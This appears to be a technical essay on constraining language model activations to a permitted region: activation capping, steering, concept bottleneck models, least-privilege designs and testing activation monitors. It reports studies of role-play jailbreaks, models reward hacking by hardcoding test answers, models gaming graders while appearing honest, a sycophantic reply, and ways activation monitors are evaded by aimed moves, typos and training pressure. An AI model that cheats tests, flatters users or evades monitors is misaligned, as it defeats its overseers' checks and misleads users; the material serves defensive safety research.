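When an activation falls outside the permitted region, the operator's system can log it, stop the reply, hand the conversation to another model or a person, or change the activation and continue. None of these responses helps if the region wrongly includes a harmful activation, because the system won't trigger them. They differ in how much of the detected harm they prevent and in how much damage a false alarm does.

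### What each response costs

Suppose the rail company's model drafts 20,000 emails a day, and the boundary wrongly excludes 2% of the harmless ones, or about 400.

| Response | A harmful email | The 400 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Goes out, and someone may notice later | 400 entries to read |
| Stop | Never goes out | 400 customers wait for a reply |
| Hand over to a person | The person decides | 20 hours of work, at three minutes each |
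| Hand over to another model | Depends on that model | 400 extra runs, perhaps with worse replies |
| Change the activation | Goes out in a different form, which may be harmless | 400 altered emails, mostly unnoticed |

Logging suits a new boundary because it shows the operator how often the boundary excludes approved emails before any customer is affected. Stopping the model prevents the most harm and makes mistakes obvious, since customers complain. A person who is handed the decision can recognise a mistake, but a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless emails for every harmful one will probably start approving them unread.

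Changing the activation does the least harm per mistake, so it can work with a fairly inaccurate boundary. It also hides the mistakes, as SaP's corrections did when they left exam scores unchanged.

A boundary can be wrong for whole groups of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compared Qwen3-32B's average default state in 31 languages with a threshold calibrated on English. Only the English average passed, and languages with less text on the web tended to fall further below the threshold. Stopping the model whenever it falls below this threshold would shut out most people who write in other languages. Changing the activations instead would let them get an answer, but the model would run on altered activations for much of the conversation.

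The operator can also add text instead of editing activations. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how 23 models from 10 organisations drifted from their usual assistant manner during long coding sessions. A single reminder in the conversation largely restored that manner, but condensing the conversation's history did not reliably restore it. The operator can use a reminder even without being able to edit the model's activations, but the model may ignore it.

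### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping, the method in *The Assistant Axis*, changes an activation only if its component along one direction is too low. The researchers found that direction by having models play roles:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as reviewer, bard and ghost, and used Claude to write five instructions for playing each one.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
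3. Another language model judged whether each reply fully played the role.
4. For each role with at least ten replies that did, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of those replies.
5. They also averaged the activations from 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself.

The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the average for the model as itself minus the mean of the role averages. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the threshold, capping replaces the activation h with

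h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Despite its name, the "cap" sets a minimum, τ, for h·v. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 4 and h = (3, 1). Then h·v is 2.6, which is 1.4 too low, so the method adds 1.4v and gets (3.84, 2.12), whose component along v is 4. For h = (5, 3), h·v is 5.4, so the method leaves h unchanged.

The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of the component along v, measured in 912,000 replies, some in character and some not. It gave a better balance of safety and ability than the 1st, 50th or 75th percentile. If ordinary assistant replies are spread evenly around their average, which is close to τ, about half of them fall below τ and need correcting. That may be acceptable when the correction is small, but an operator who stopped the model at τ instead would lose at least half of its ordinary replies.

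Capping was useful only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, each with its own axis and threshold. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers capped activations at every token, including those in the user's messages. This matters because the model draws on earlier tokens through attention as it writes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count 64,000 separate links from the first 100 tokens to the next one in Llama 3 70B. If the operator capped only the tokens the model writes, those tokens could still draw on uncapped activations from the user's messages.

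The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the paper's three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. It caused no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

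The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the result is probably a little optimistic. A true loss of a point or two could also go unnoticed, since the largest test had only 1,400 questions.

Capping also helped in conversations where nobody was attempting a jailbreak. One simulated user gradually became convinced that they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, its replies to the same messages expressed doubt and encouraged healthier behaviour.

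Models drifted furthest from the assistant character in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI, and stayed close to it when helping with code. Capping therefore probably changes the most activations when users are distressed, so an operator should test those conversations separately.

### What the Assistant Axis leaves out

Capping restricts what kind of character the model plays much more than what it writes about. The researchers identified the main directions along which the roles differ. In 18,777 ordinary chat replies, these directions together explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text. Capping could therefore allow a calm, professional email about nerve agents as easily as one about train tickets.

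The axis also doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the demon would exclude the angel too, even though a model playing a demon gives more harmful replies. The researchers had models play each of the 275 roles and asked them harmful questions. A model's position on the axis while playing a role had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave a harmful answer, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation.

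Still, models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The cap is a reasonable defence against jailbreaks that rely on role-play, as long as the operator doesn't treat it as a complete specification.

The axis itself varies between languages. In the study of 31 languages, two separate estimates of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the Swahili and English axes had a similarity of only 0.378. Pushing an activation ten units along the English axis would therefore move it less than four units along the Swahili one. Even so, strong pushes towards the assistant along either axis reduced harmful replies by similar amounts in the nine languages tested. An operator with users in several languages should probably recalibrate the threshold before adjusting the direction.

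### Adding a vector, capping and flooring

The simplest alternative to capping is to add the same vector to every activation. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared the two on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, such as by writing the expected answers into its code.

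To find a direction for cheating, they compared passages of reasoning in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it declined. If p is an activation's component along a direction, the three methods do the following:

- **Addition** replaces p with p + s, for a fixed s.
- **A cap** replaces p with τ if p is above τ.
- **A floor** replaces p with τ if p is below τ.

Suppose three tokens have cheating components of 5, 2 and −9. A cap at −4 keeps every activation's component at or below −4, so these become −4, −4 and −9. Adding −6 to each component doesn't guarantee that limit. It changes them to −1, −4 and −15, which leaves the first token above −4 and moves the third much lower even though it was already below −4.

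A cap along one direction is the same as a floor along the opposite direction, so the Assistant Axis method counts as a floor. In practice, caps and floors differ in what the chosen direction represents. Meek and colleagues used caps to limit something unwanted and floors to supply something missing. Their floors used a direction taken from reasoning that cited written rules against cheating.

They also trained "optimised" vectors to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. The table shows some of the settings they tried, with 60 runs each on the faulty tasks and 60 on the original versions:

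| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap on the cheating direction at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap on the cheating direction at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Adding −4 along the cheating direction | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised vector, addition of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Floor on the rules direction at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
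| Adding 8 along the rules direction | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Floors did worst, while caps and addition both nearly eliminated cheating. Adding an optimised vector gave the best figures overall. The differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods, because with 60 runs a measured rate of 75% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 83%.

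Some of the honest submissions may occur because steering makes the model submit a failing solution sooner, since the direction away from cheating also points partly towards finishing the task.

If addition works at least as well, the case for capping depends on it having fewer side effects. Meek and colleagues argue that capping changes fewer tokens, and changes them less. Suppose each change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of derailing the model. Over 80,000 tokens, changing every token would derail about 55% of runs, while changing 5% of the tokens would derail about 4%. A cap also leaves a smaller range of activations for the operator to study.

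The strongest settings produced more degenerate answers, such as broken text, on 309 questions outside programming. Without steering, the model cheated on 42% of them and gave degenerate answers to 4%. Adding a strong optimised vector cut cheating to 6% but raised degenerate answers to 11%. A moderate cap cut cheating to 23%, with 3% degenerate answers. The researchers had to choose new strengths and thresholds using 91 other questions, so an operator can't assume that a cap calibrated on one kind of work suits another.

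Putting the rules in the prompt worked about as well as most of the steering, but most of the benefit disappeared when the user added one sentence telling the model to disregard them. That test didn't include the caps, so it doesn't show that the caps would hold up better.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can do much more damage when it doesn't adjust to what the model is doing. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a latent that made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse requests. They held the latent at a fixed strength instead of keeping it within a range.

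| Strength of the latent | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The model's exam scores fell even though the researchers found no case of it refusing an exam question. On MMLU, it had become much more likely to choose answer C. Holding a latent for Western philosophy at a high strength could lower scores even more, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. In one case, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

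These results come from an old, small model and one layer's dictionary, but O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also lists conditional steering among the remedies for excessive refusals. A cap is conditional in the same sense, because it does nothing until an activation crosses the threshold.

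The damage also depends on the layer and the strength of the change. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) recommends first setting a limit on lost ability, then looking for the layer and strength that most change the target behaviour within that limit. The rail company might accept a loss of one point on a set of its own approved emails and reject any cap that causes a larger loss, however much harm the cap prevents.

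Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering a model for a harmless purpose can shrink its safety margin, so operators should repeat their safety tests after any such change rather than test only the model's abilities.

Steering can also affect work unrelated to its purpose. When Meek and colleagues pushed activations towards cheating while the model wrote short stories, the characters lied more often. Pushing away from cheating made the characters somewhat more honest, which might also be unwanted in fiction.

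### Why a corrected activation may be unnatural

A model's later layers learned to process the activations that earlier layers produce. A correction can create an activation that is inside the permitted region but that the earlier layers would never produce.

Suppose natural activations in two dimensions average (3, 3), each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Enforcing a floor of 3 on the first coordinate moves an activation at (1, 1) to (3, 1). This reduces its Euclidean distance from the average from 2.83 to 2, but raises its Mahalanobis distance from 2.11 to 3.33, because natural activations with a first coordinate of 3 rarely have a second coordinate as low as 1. If the region also limited the Mahalanobis distance to 3, the correction would satisfy the floor but push the activation past the distance limit.

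The correction could move the second coordinate by the amount that usually goes with the change in the first. That would give (3, 2.6), with a Mahalanobis distance of only 0.67. But it would also change something the operator hadn't meant to, such as the subject of the text.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all produce unnatural ones. Some of these are harmless, because the difference has no effect on later layers. Others turn on parts of the network that are normally inactive.

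In one of their small examples, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative, which is the case for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to (0, 0, 1, 0), a natural activation from class B, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as intended, but the entire score for A comes from the unit that natural inputs never activate.

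An extended version of the network has a third class, C, and an extra input for context. The same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts and C in others, including contexts that would not normally produce C. A capped model could similarly behave well in all the operator's tests and then fail in a context the tests didn't cover.

### Testing corrected activations

One test compares many corrected activations with natural ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the averages and covariances of two sets are. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this distance on Llama 8B. It was 6.91 between real activations and SAE reconstructions, compared with a baseline of 2.60 between two sets of real activations. An operator who deletes reconstruction error therefore constantly gives later layers somewhat unnatural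 activations.

For a cap, the corrected and natural sets should come from text on similar subjects, or the distance between them will partly reflect the difference in subject. The operator should also measure the Mahalanobis distance of each correction, because a few extreme ones may barely affect the average.

Another test is to make small random changes to a corrected activation and measure how much the model's output changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that such changes affect the output less when made to real activations than to artificial ones assembled from latents. If the output changes more than usual, the correction has probably left the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

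The operator can also check whether the correction relies on an unnatural activation by moving the corrected activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations that have the intended property. In the example with classes A and B, this step switches off the normally inactive unit, and the network no longer outputs A. If a capped model stops refusing after the same step, the refusal probably depended on an unnatural activation.

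Luo and colleagues offer a way to repair corrections that fail these tests. They trained a separate network on a billion activations to turn random noise into realistic activations. To repair an edited activation, they mix it with noise and let the network remove the noise in 20 steps. This made the model's writing more fluent at the same steering strength. The repair could move an activation back outside the region, so the membership test would have to be run again.

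Grant and colleagues point out that staying close to natural activations lowers the risk of switching on normally inactive parts of the network but doesn't remove it. They recommend testing each edit in a range of contexts, since testing every context is impossible. The rail company would test the cap on complaints, refunds, long conversations and every language its customers use, and compare the replies with uncapped ones.

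## Building the restriction into the model

A runtime check acts only after the model has produced a forbidden activation. An operator could instead use a model that can perform only permitted computation. The most developed attempt at this forces the model's predictions through a layer of named concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. The first part of the network estimates how strongly each named concept is present in the input. The second part receives only those estimates and usually adds them up with fixed weights.

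Suppose such a model rates restaurant reviews using three features: "amazing flavours" with a weight of 2, "generous portions" with a weight of 1 and "overpriced" with a weight of −4. If a review has a strength of 1 on each feature, its score is −1 and the model calls it negative. Setting "overpriced" to zero raises the score to 3. The second part of the model receives only these features as input, so the complaint about price should no longer affect the score.

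In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this with real reviews and 248 concepts. Their model was as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned one (98.1% against 97.8%). Removing "overpriced" changed its classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model labelled 2,162 of these (79%) as describing something as overpriced. Either that model missed the complaint in the others, or the "overpriced" strength also reflected something else.

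Writing text requires far more concepts than rating reviews, too many to list. The text-writing version, built on Llama 3 8B, therefore has unnamed units alongside the named ones. The model could bypass the bottleneck by passing information about the named concepts through the unnamed units. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the named concepts from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make its predictions no better than chance.

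They then set one subject's unit to a high value and the others to zero, and checked whether the model wrote about that subject. On a dataset with 14 subjects, it did so 76% of the time with the extra training and 21% without it. Both versions recognised the subject of existing text about 99% of the time, so a named unit can detect its concept almost perfectly and still have little control over what the model writes. Even with the extra training, the unnamed units may still carry information about the subject in a nonlinear form, which a linear classifier can't find.

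### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, released a much larger concept bottleneck model in February 2026. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept module between its last layer and the matrix that scores each possible token. The module splits the activation h into three parts:

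h = k + u + ε

- k is the sum of the directions of named concepts, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. There are 33,732 of them, and at most 32 contribute to a token.
- u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels. At most 128 contribute to a token.
- ε is an unnamed remainder, the counterpart of an SAE's reconstruction error.

Because the scoring step is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder.

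An automatic system labels short chunks of text with the named concepts, but the labels don't show which token in a chunk expresses a concept. If a concept's strengths on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, training treats its probability of appearing in the chunk as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 93%, so one strong token is enough to make the probability high. A permit list that acts on every token would need more precise labels. Madsen and colleagues did use token-level labels for a short part of training, to make the model respond to steering.

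Named and discovered concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the model's predictions before instruction training and 89.3% after it, with the remainder accounting for the rest. The measure combines the two kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. It also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers a token's score. If named concepts add 5 to the score, discovered ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 89%, but deleting the remainder would cut the score by a third, from 3 to 2.

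The discovered concepts would need the same review as SAE latents. Examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. A rail company that permitted only named concepts might exclude the one for British spelling, and its model might then use the wrong spelling when writing about trains.

### Why the remainder matters

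*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design with no remainder, so every prediction had to go through a concept. Madsen and colleagues later tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but kept the remainder. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

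Because ε is the remainder, k, u and ε always add up to the original activation, however badly the concepts describe it. So the module explains the model's last step but doesn't restrict it. To remove a concept, the system has to calculate ε first and then delete the concept from the sum. If the system calculated ε after the deletion, ε would put back exactly what had been deleted.

A strict permit list would delete every unlisted concept and the remainder too, so the activation at that point could only be a combination of permitted directions. This may reduce performance less in the finished model than in the small one, because training sometimes dropped the remainder at random. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The company's own safety demonstration, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), works more like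 a ban list. The operator finds the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppresses them.

Even a strict list would act only after the last layer, so the bottleneck removes a concept's direct influence on the next token but leaves the earlier reasoning intact. In Anthropic's spider example, deleting the spider concept just before the output would probably not change the answer, 8 legs, because earlier layers would already have used the concept. Later tokens can also draw on the unedited activations through attention.

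Suppression in Steerling-8B therefore also pushes activations in earlier layers away from the concept, much as runtime steering does. At the output, simply subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" had the side effect of promoting tokens that pointed the opposite way, including "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues now lower only the scores of tokens that the concept favours.

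Being able to control named concepts doesn't guarantee useful corrections. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested interventions on Steerling-8B's concepts and on an ordinary model's activations. It concludes that such methods cannot correct a model's errors, even when the model's internal representations are nearly perfect.

### Leakage

A bottleneck also fails if a concept's strength carries information not covered by its name. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, so an operator who permits "sports" also permits gender.

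Leakage happens easily because a strength can take many values. Suppose "refunds" has a strength of 0.90 in most complaints and 0.91 when the customer seems unlikely to argue. The label is right in both cases, but later parts of the model could use the difference to decide whom to refuse. Training encourages this whenever the extra information improves predictions.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage in image classifiers by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. The labels are as varied as before but have no connection with the image or its class. A model that uses only what the labels mean should be unable to classify images after this training. If it still can, its concept strengths must be carrying information other than what the labels mean.

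A second test replaces the concept strengths in models trained on the true labels with standard values for the correct labels. Accuracy drops if a model relied on anything beyond those labels. One existing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final step read the class from the exact strengths. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an obvious remedy, which is to round each concept's strength to yes or no. This limits how much information one concept can carry, but combinations of concepts can still carry a lot. Choosing 32 active concepts out of 33,732 can convey about 364 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17. A model could in principle use meaningless combinations of permitted concepts as a code.

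Steerling-8B's training reduces leakage by sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the true labels, which carry no extra information. In a small-scale test of how long to keep using the true labels, Madsen and colleagues rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept favoured matched its label. The rating reached about 3.7 when they kept using true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out early. For the final model, they phased the labels out late, and the rating was 3.8.

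Information can also spread between the named and discovered concepts. A penalty that measures their overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training. An operator who deletes a named concept should therefore check whether discovered concepts also carry its information, using the same kind of probe audit used for absorption in SAEs.

### Least-privilege language models

In computer security, the rule of least privilege gives each program or user only the access needed for the job. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the inside of a language model. It defines privilege as the set of internal computations the model can reach while handling a request. A monitor reads signals such as the prompt or the user's role, an allocator chooses a privilege setting, and an enforcer applies it.

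The enforcer changes the matrices inside the model. It writes each chosen matrix as a sum of simple pieces and uses only the first g of them:

W(g) = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_g a_gᵀ

Each piece takes the dot product of the input with a and multiplies b by the result. Suppose a₁ = (3, 0), b₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and b₂ = (0, 1). With g = 2, the input (1, 2) gives (3, 2). With g = 1, it gives (3, 0), and the second coordinate is zero for every input.

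The matrix's output therefore stays inside a permitted region without any test or correction. But the restriction applies only to that output, and the full activation also includes what other parts of the model add to it.

Simply cutting pieces from a trained model badly damages it, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tuned the pieces, at each step training the model at full privilege and at one randomly chosen lower privilege setting. They then tested Pythia-1B, a small language model, on whether the brackets in a string match. Accuracy fell as they lowered the setting, especially on the hardest strings. Starting low and raising the setting only when the model was uncertain met the same accuracy targets with less privilege on average, but took extra runs.

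The researchers also reduced individual blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured its exam scores by subject. Most reductions had no significant effect, but a few hurt particular subjects. By searching for combinations of blocks to reduce, they lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving scores in other subjects. Probes recovered much less information at low settings, which suggests that the model had lost the ability rather than merely withholding answers.

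A lower setting still doesn't specify which topics are allowed. Reducing the rail company's model to the least privilege that produces fluent emails could remove its ability to plan a journey with four changes and a railcard but leave its ability to write phishing emails, because phishing emails are easier.

A single setting can't express most lists of topics, because each setting includes everything available at the lower ones. Suppose one customer needs trains but not chemistry, and another needs chemistry but not trains. Whichever customer has the higher setting gets both. Separate settings for each block avoid this, but someone has to test each subject to find the blocks that matter for it. The chemistry experiment worked this way, so it is a ban list and gives no reason to expect that a harmful skill nobody tested would disappear.

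Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further fine-tuning might recover suppressed abilities, and that their method doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts what a model can learn from new training data. If v is the direction of an unwanted concept, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation h during fine-tuning with

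h − (h·v)v

With the vectors from the capping example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), removing the component along v leaves (1.44, −1.08). Later layers receive the same vector whatever that component was, so training can't reinforce its use there and has to fit the data another way. SHIFT's best result also came from training with unwanted latents removed.

After fine-tuning, the operator stops removing v and runs the model normally. The finished model can still produce activations along v, so the method doesn't create a permitted region. The model could also have learned the unwanted behaviour through a direction that the operator didn't remove. In a permit-list system, the method belongs before deployment, where it might make the model less likely to leave the permitted region.

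### Choosing between built-in restrictions and runtime checks

| Approach | Main cost | What it can miss | How to undo it | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check | Extra work on every token, and false blocks | Whatever the probe or dictionary misses | Switch it off | That the test ran and what it decided |
| Concept bottleneck | Training with concept labels | Leakage, the remainder and earlier layers | Restore the concept | Each concept's exact contribution to a score |
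| Least privilege | Fine-tuning, and weaker performance | Harm within the remaining ability | Raise the setting | How many pieces each matrix uses |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Finding directions before fine-tuning | Directions nobody chose | Return to the earlier weights | The training code and the removed directions |

The compute needed to build a bottleneck into a model varies greatly. Sun and colleagues converted an existing model in about the time that ordinary fine-tuning takes. Steerling-8B needed about 161,000 GPU-hours for its first stage of training alone. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. An operator who already depends on a stronger model may need far fewer resources to add a runtime check than to replace the model.

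Built-in restrictions give an auditor something more exact to check. Anyone with the weights can confirm that a matrix uses only 40 pieces, or that a deleted concept adds nothing to a token's score. But as with a runtime check, an auditor still has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the concept's name is accurate and whether 40 pieces are too few for the model to write a scam.

Reversibility also makes a restriction harder to audit. If the full weights stay on the server, the operator can raise the privilege setting or restore a concept after the auditor has left. The operator could instead delete the unused pieces from the file, along with the unlisted concepts and the code that passes on the remainder. The auditor could then verify the restriction by checking the file and evidence that the server runs it. But the rail company would have to install and audit a new file whenever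 it needed a deleted concept for its emails.

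## Testing the region against inputs and training that push on it

Most tests so far have used text and models that were produced without the boundary in mind. In practice, a person can word a request so that its activations pass, training can reward the model for staying inside the region, or a model can change its own activations because it has learned that they are measured. Research has shown that each can defeat an activation monitor.

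A person can change only the input text, and usually learns only whether the system blocked the reply. Training changes the model's weights and can use the exact score at every step. A model that adapts its own activations can't change its weights, but it acts in the same layers the operator reads.

### How far an activation has to move

A linear probe flags an activation h if its score, w·h + b, is positive. The shortest move that takes a flagged activation to the boundary has length

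distance = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖

and goes directly against w. The division matters because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use the same formula to measure how close harmless inputs are to a false alarm.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −455 and h = (80, 60). The score w · h + b is 240 + 240 − 455 = 25, and w has length 5, so h is 25/5 = 5 from the boundary. That distance is 5% of h's length, which is 100. Subtracting (3, 4) from h gives (77, 56), which scores zero, and a slightly larger move passes. The old and new activations point in almost the same direction, so later layers would probably treat them similarly.

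In 4,096 dimensions, a random move of that length would almost never cross the boundary. Typically only 1/64 of a random move's length lies along w, so a move of 5 would change the distance by about 0.08. A random move would typically have to be about 320 long to cross, more than three times the length of the activation. An operator who tests a boundary with random noise could therefore conclude that it is very robust, even though an aimed move only 5% as long as the activation would cross it.

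The formula gives the least movement required, but it doesn't measure how hard that movement is to cause. The real difficulty may be much greater, because only some of the vectors near h correspond to text that a person could write or to activations that the model could produce.

### Why average accuracy does not reveal this

Accuracy measures how many examples are on the right side of the boundary and ignores how far they are from it. Two probes could each classify 990 of 1,000 test examples correctly even if the typical distance to the boundary is 5% of the activation's length for one and 40% for the other. AUC has the same limitation because it depends only on the order of the scores.

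Even accidental changes to the input can cause failures that an average measure such as AUC hides. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activation on the last token of the user's message. Adding ordinary typing errors to the test messages, which changed 3.3 characters on average, lowered the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious prompts caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the probe missed more than five times as many. Moving the threshold couldn't restore both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

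The typos usually didn't change how the model interpreted the message, but they did change its activations. At the token with the typo, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average while keeping about the same length, so it moved by 73% to 94% of that length. The effect faded quickly. Ten tokens later, at the end of the message, one kind of typo turned the activation by 4.7 degrees, moving it by about 8% of its length. That is more than the 5% in the example above, though a typo doesn't push the activation specifically toward the boundary.

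The operator should therefore report distances as well as accuracy, especially for the forbidden examples nearest the boundary. The operator should also test new sources of text separately. When David and colleagues tested five probe designs on datasets left out of training, the designs' average AUCs ranged from only 0.81 to 0.92, even before any typos were added to the text.

### Whether a permit list is harder to evade

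A forbidden activation can satisfy a ban list by leaving the few areas someone thought to exclude, whereas a permit list also blocks the directions nobody listed. Suppose a forbidden request activates two latents with perpendicular directions, at strengths of 3 and 4, and the permit list includes neither. If a ban list names only the first, the activation has to move a distance of 3 to remove that latent's contribution. To satisfy the permit list, it has to remove both contributions, which requires moving a distance of 5, and each further latent missing from the permit list increases that distance.

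The longer move protects only if it also removes the forbidden content. For the rail company, it would probably remove that content from an email about explosives, but not from a phishing email, which closely resembles approved ones. Absorption makes this worse because a permitted latent can carry part of a forbidden direction.

Forbidden content can also be in the reconstruction error, because the limit on that error has to be loose. A permit list therefore leaves two main things to test: what the model can do with permitted latents alone, and how much reconstruction error it can use without being blocked.

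The latents are also less stable than the activations they describe. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 8B:

| Change to the text | What happened |
|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same |
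| One token chosen to disturb the latents | Roughly 20% to 30% stayed the same |
| The same kind of adversarial change, read by a linear probe on the original activations | The share of concepts missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points |

The activations still contained the concept, but the dictionary encoded them with different latents. As with absorption, a ban list can therefore miss a concept and a permit list can wrongly block one. If 60 latents are active and switching to a harmless synonym replaces a third of them, the permit list has to include all of the about 20 new latents.

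That strictness gives some protection. When Li and colleagues tried to make one text's latents resemble those of an unrelated text, the best overlap was only a little over half. A strict check would block any of the remaining latents that weren't on the list. But the list contains latents from thousands of approved texts, so it is easier to match than the latents of a single text.

For a narrow job, then, a permit list should be harder to evade on subjects far from the permitted work, but not much harder on misuse that closely resembles it. A general assistant's much broader list would lose most of this advantage. A strict list also makes the model easier to disrupt, because anyone who can add text to its input may be able to trigger a block.

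### Training on the measure

An operator who sees too many blocks may want to train the model to stay inside the region. Such training can make the model safer, but it also changes what passing the test means.

Suppose one reply in 100 is harmful, and the region excludes 95% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones. About one in 1,900 of the replies that pass is harmful. If training then teaches the model to produce harmful replies that pass as often as harmless ones, one passing reply in 100 is harmful, the same as with no test, and the operator sees fewer blocked replies than before.

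*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes this a practical concern. It examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the process that scores its work. The study used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training.

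They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
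|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version looks very honest if it believes the grader prefers honesty, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would act under a different grader. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, though its strength varied. Training a separate open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

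Højmark and colleagues treat a monitor in a deployed system as a kind of grader. Their experiments didn't involve a permitted region, so applying their result to one is a reasonable inference. If the reward depends on staying inside the region, a safer model and a model that has only learned to pass the test will both stay inside, so the operator can't use the region to tell which one the training produced.

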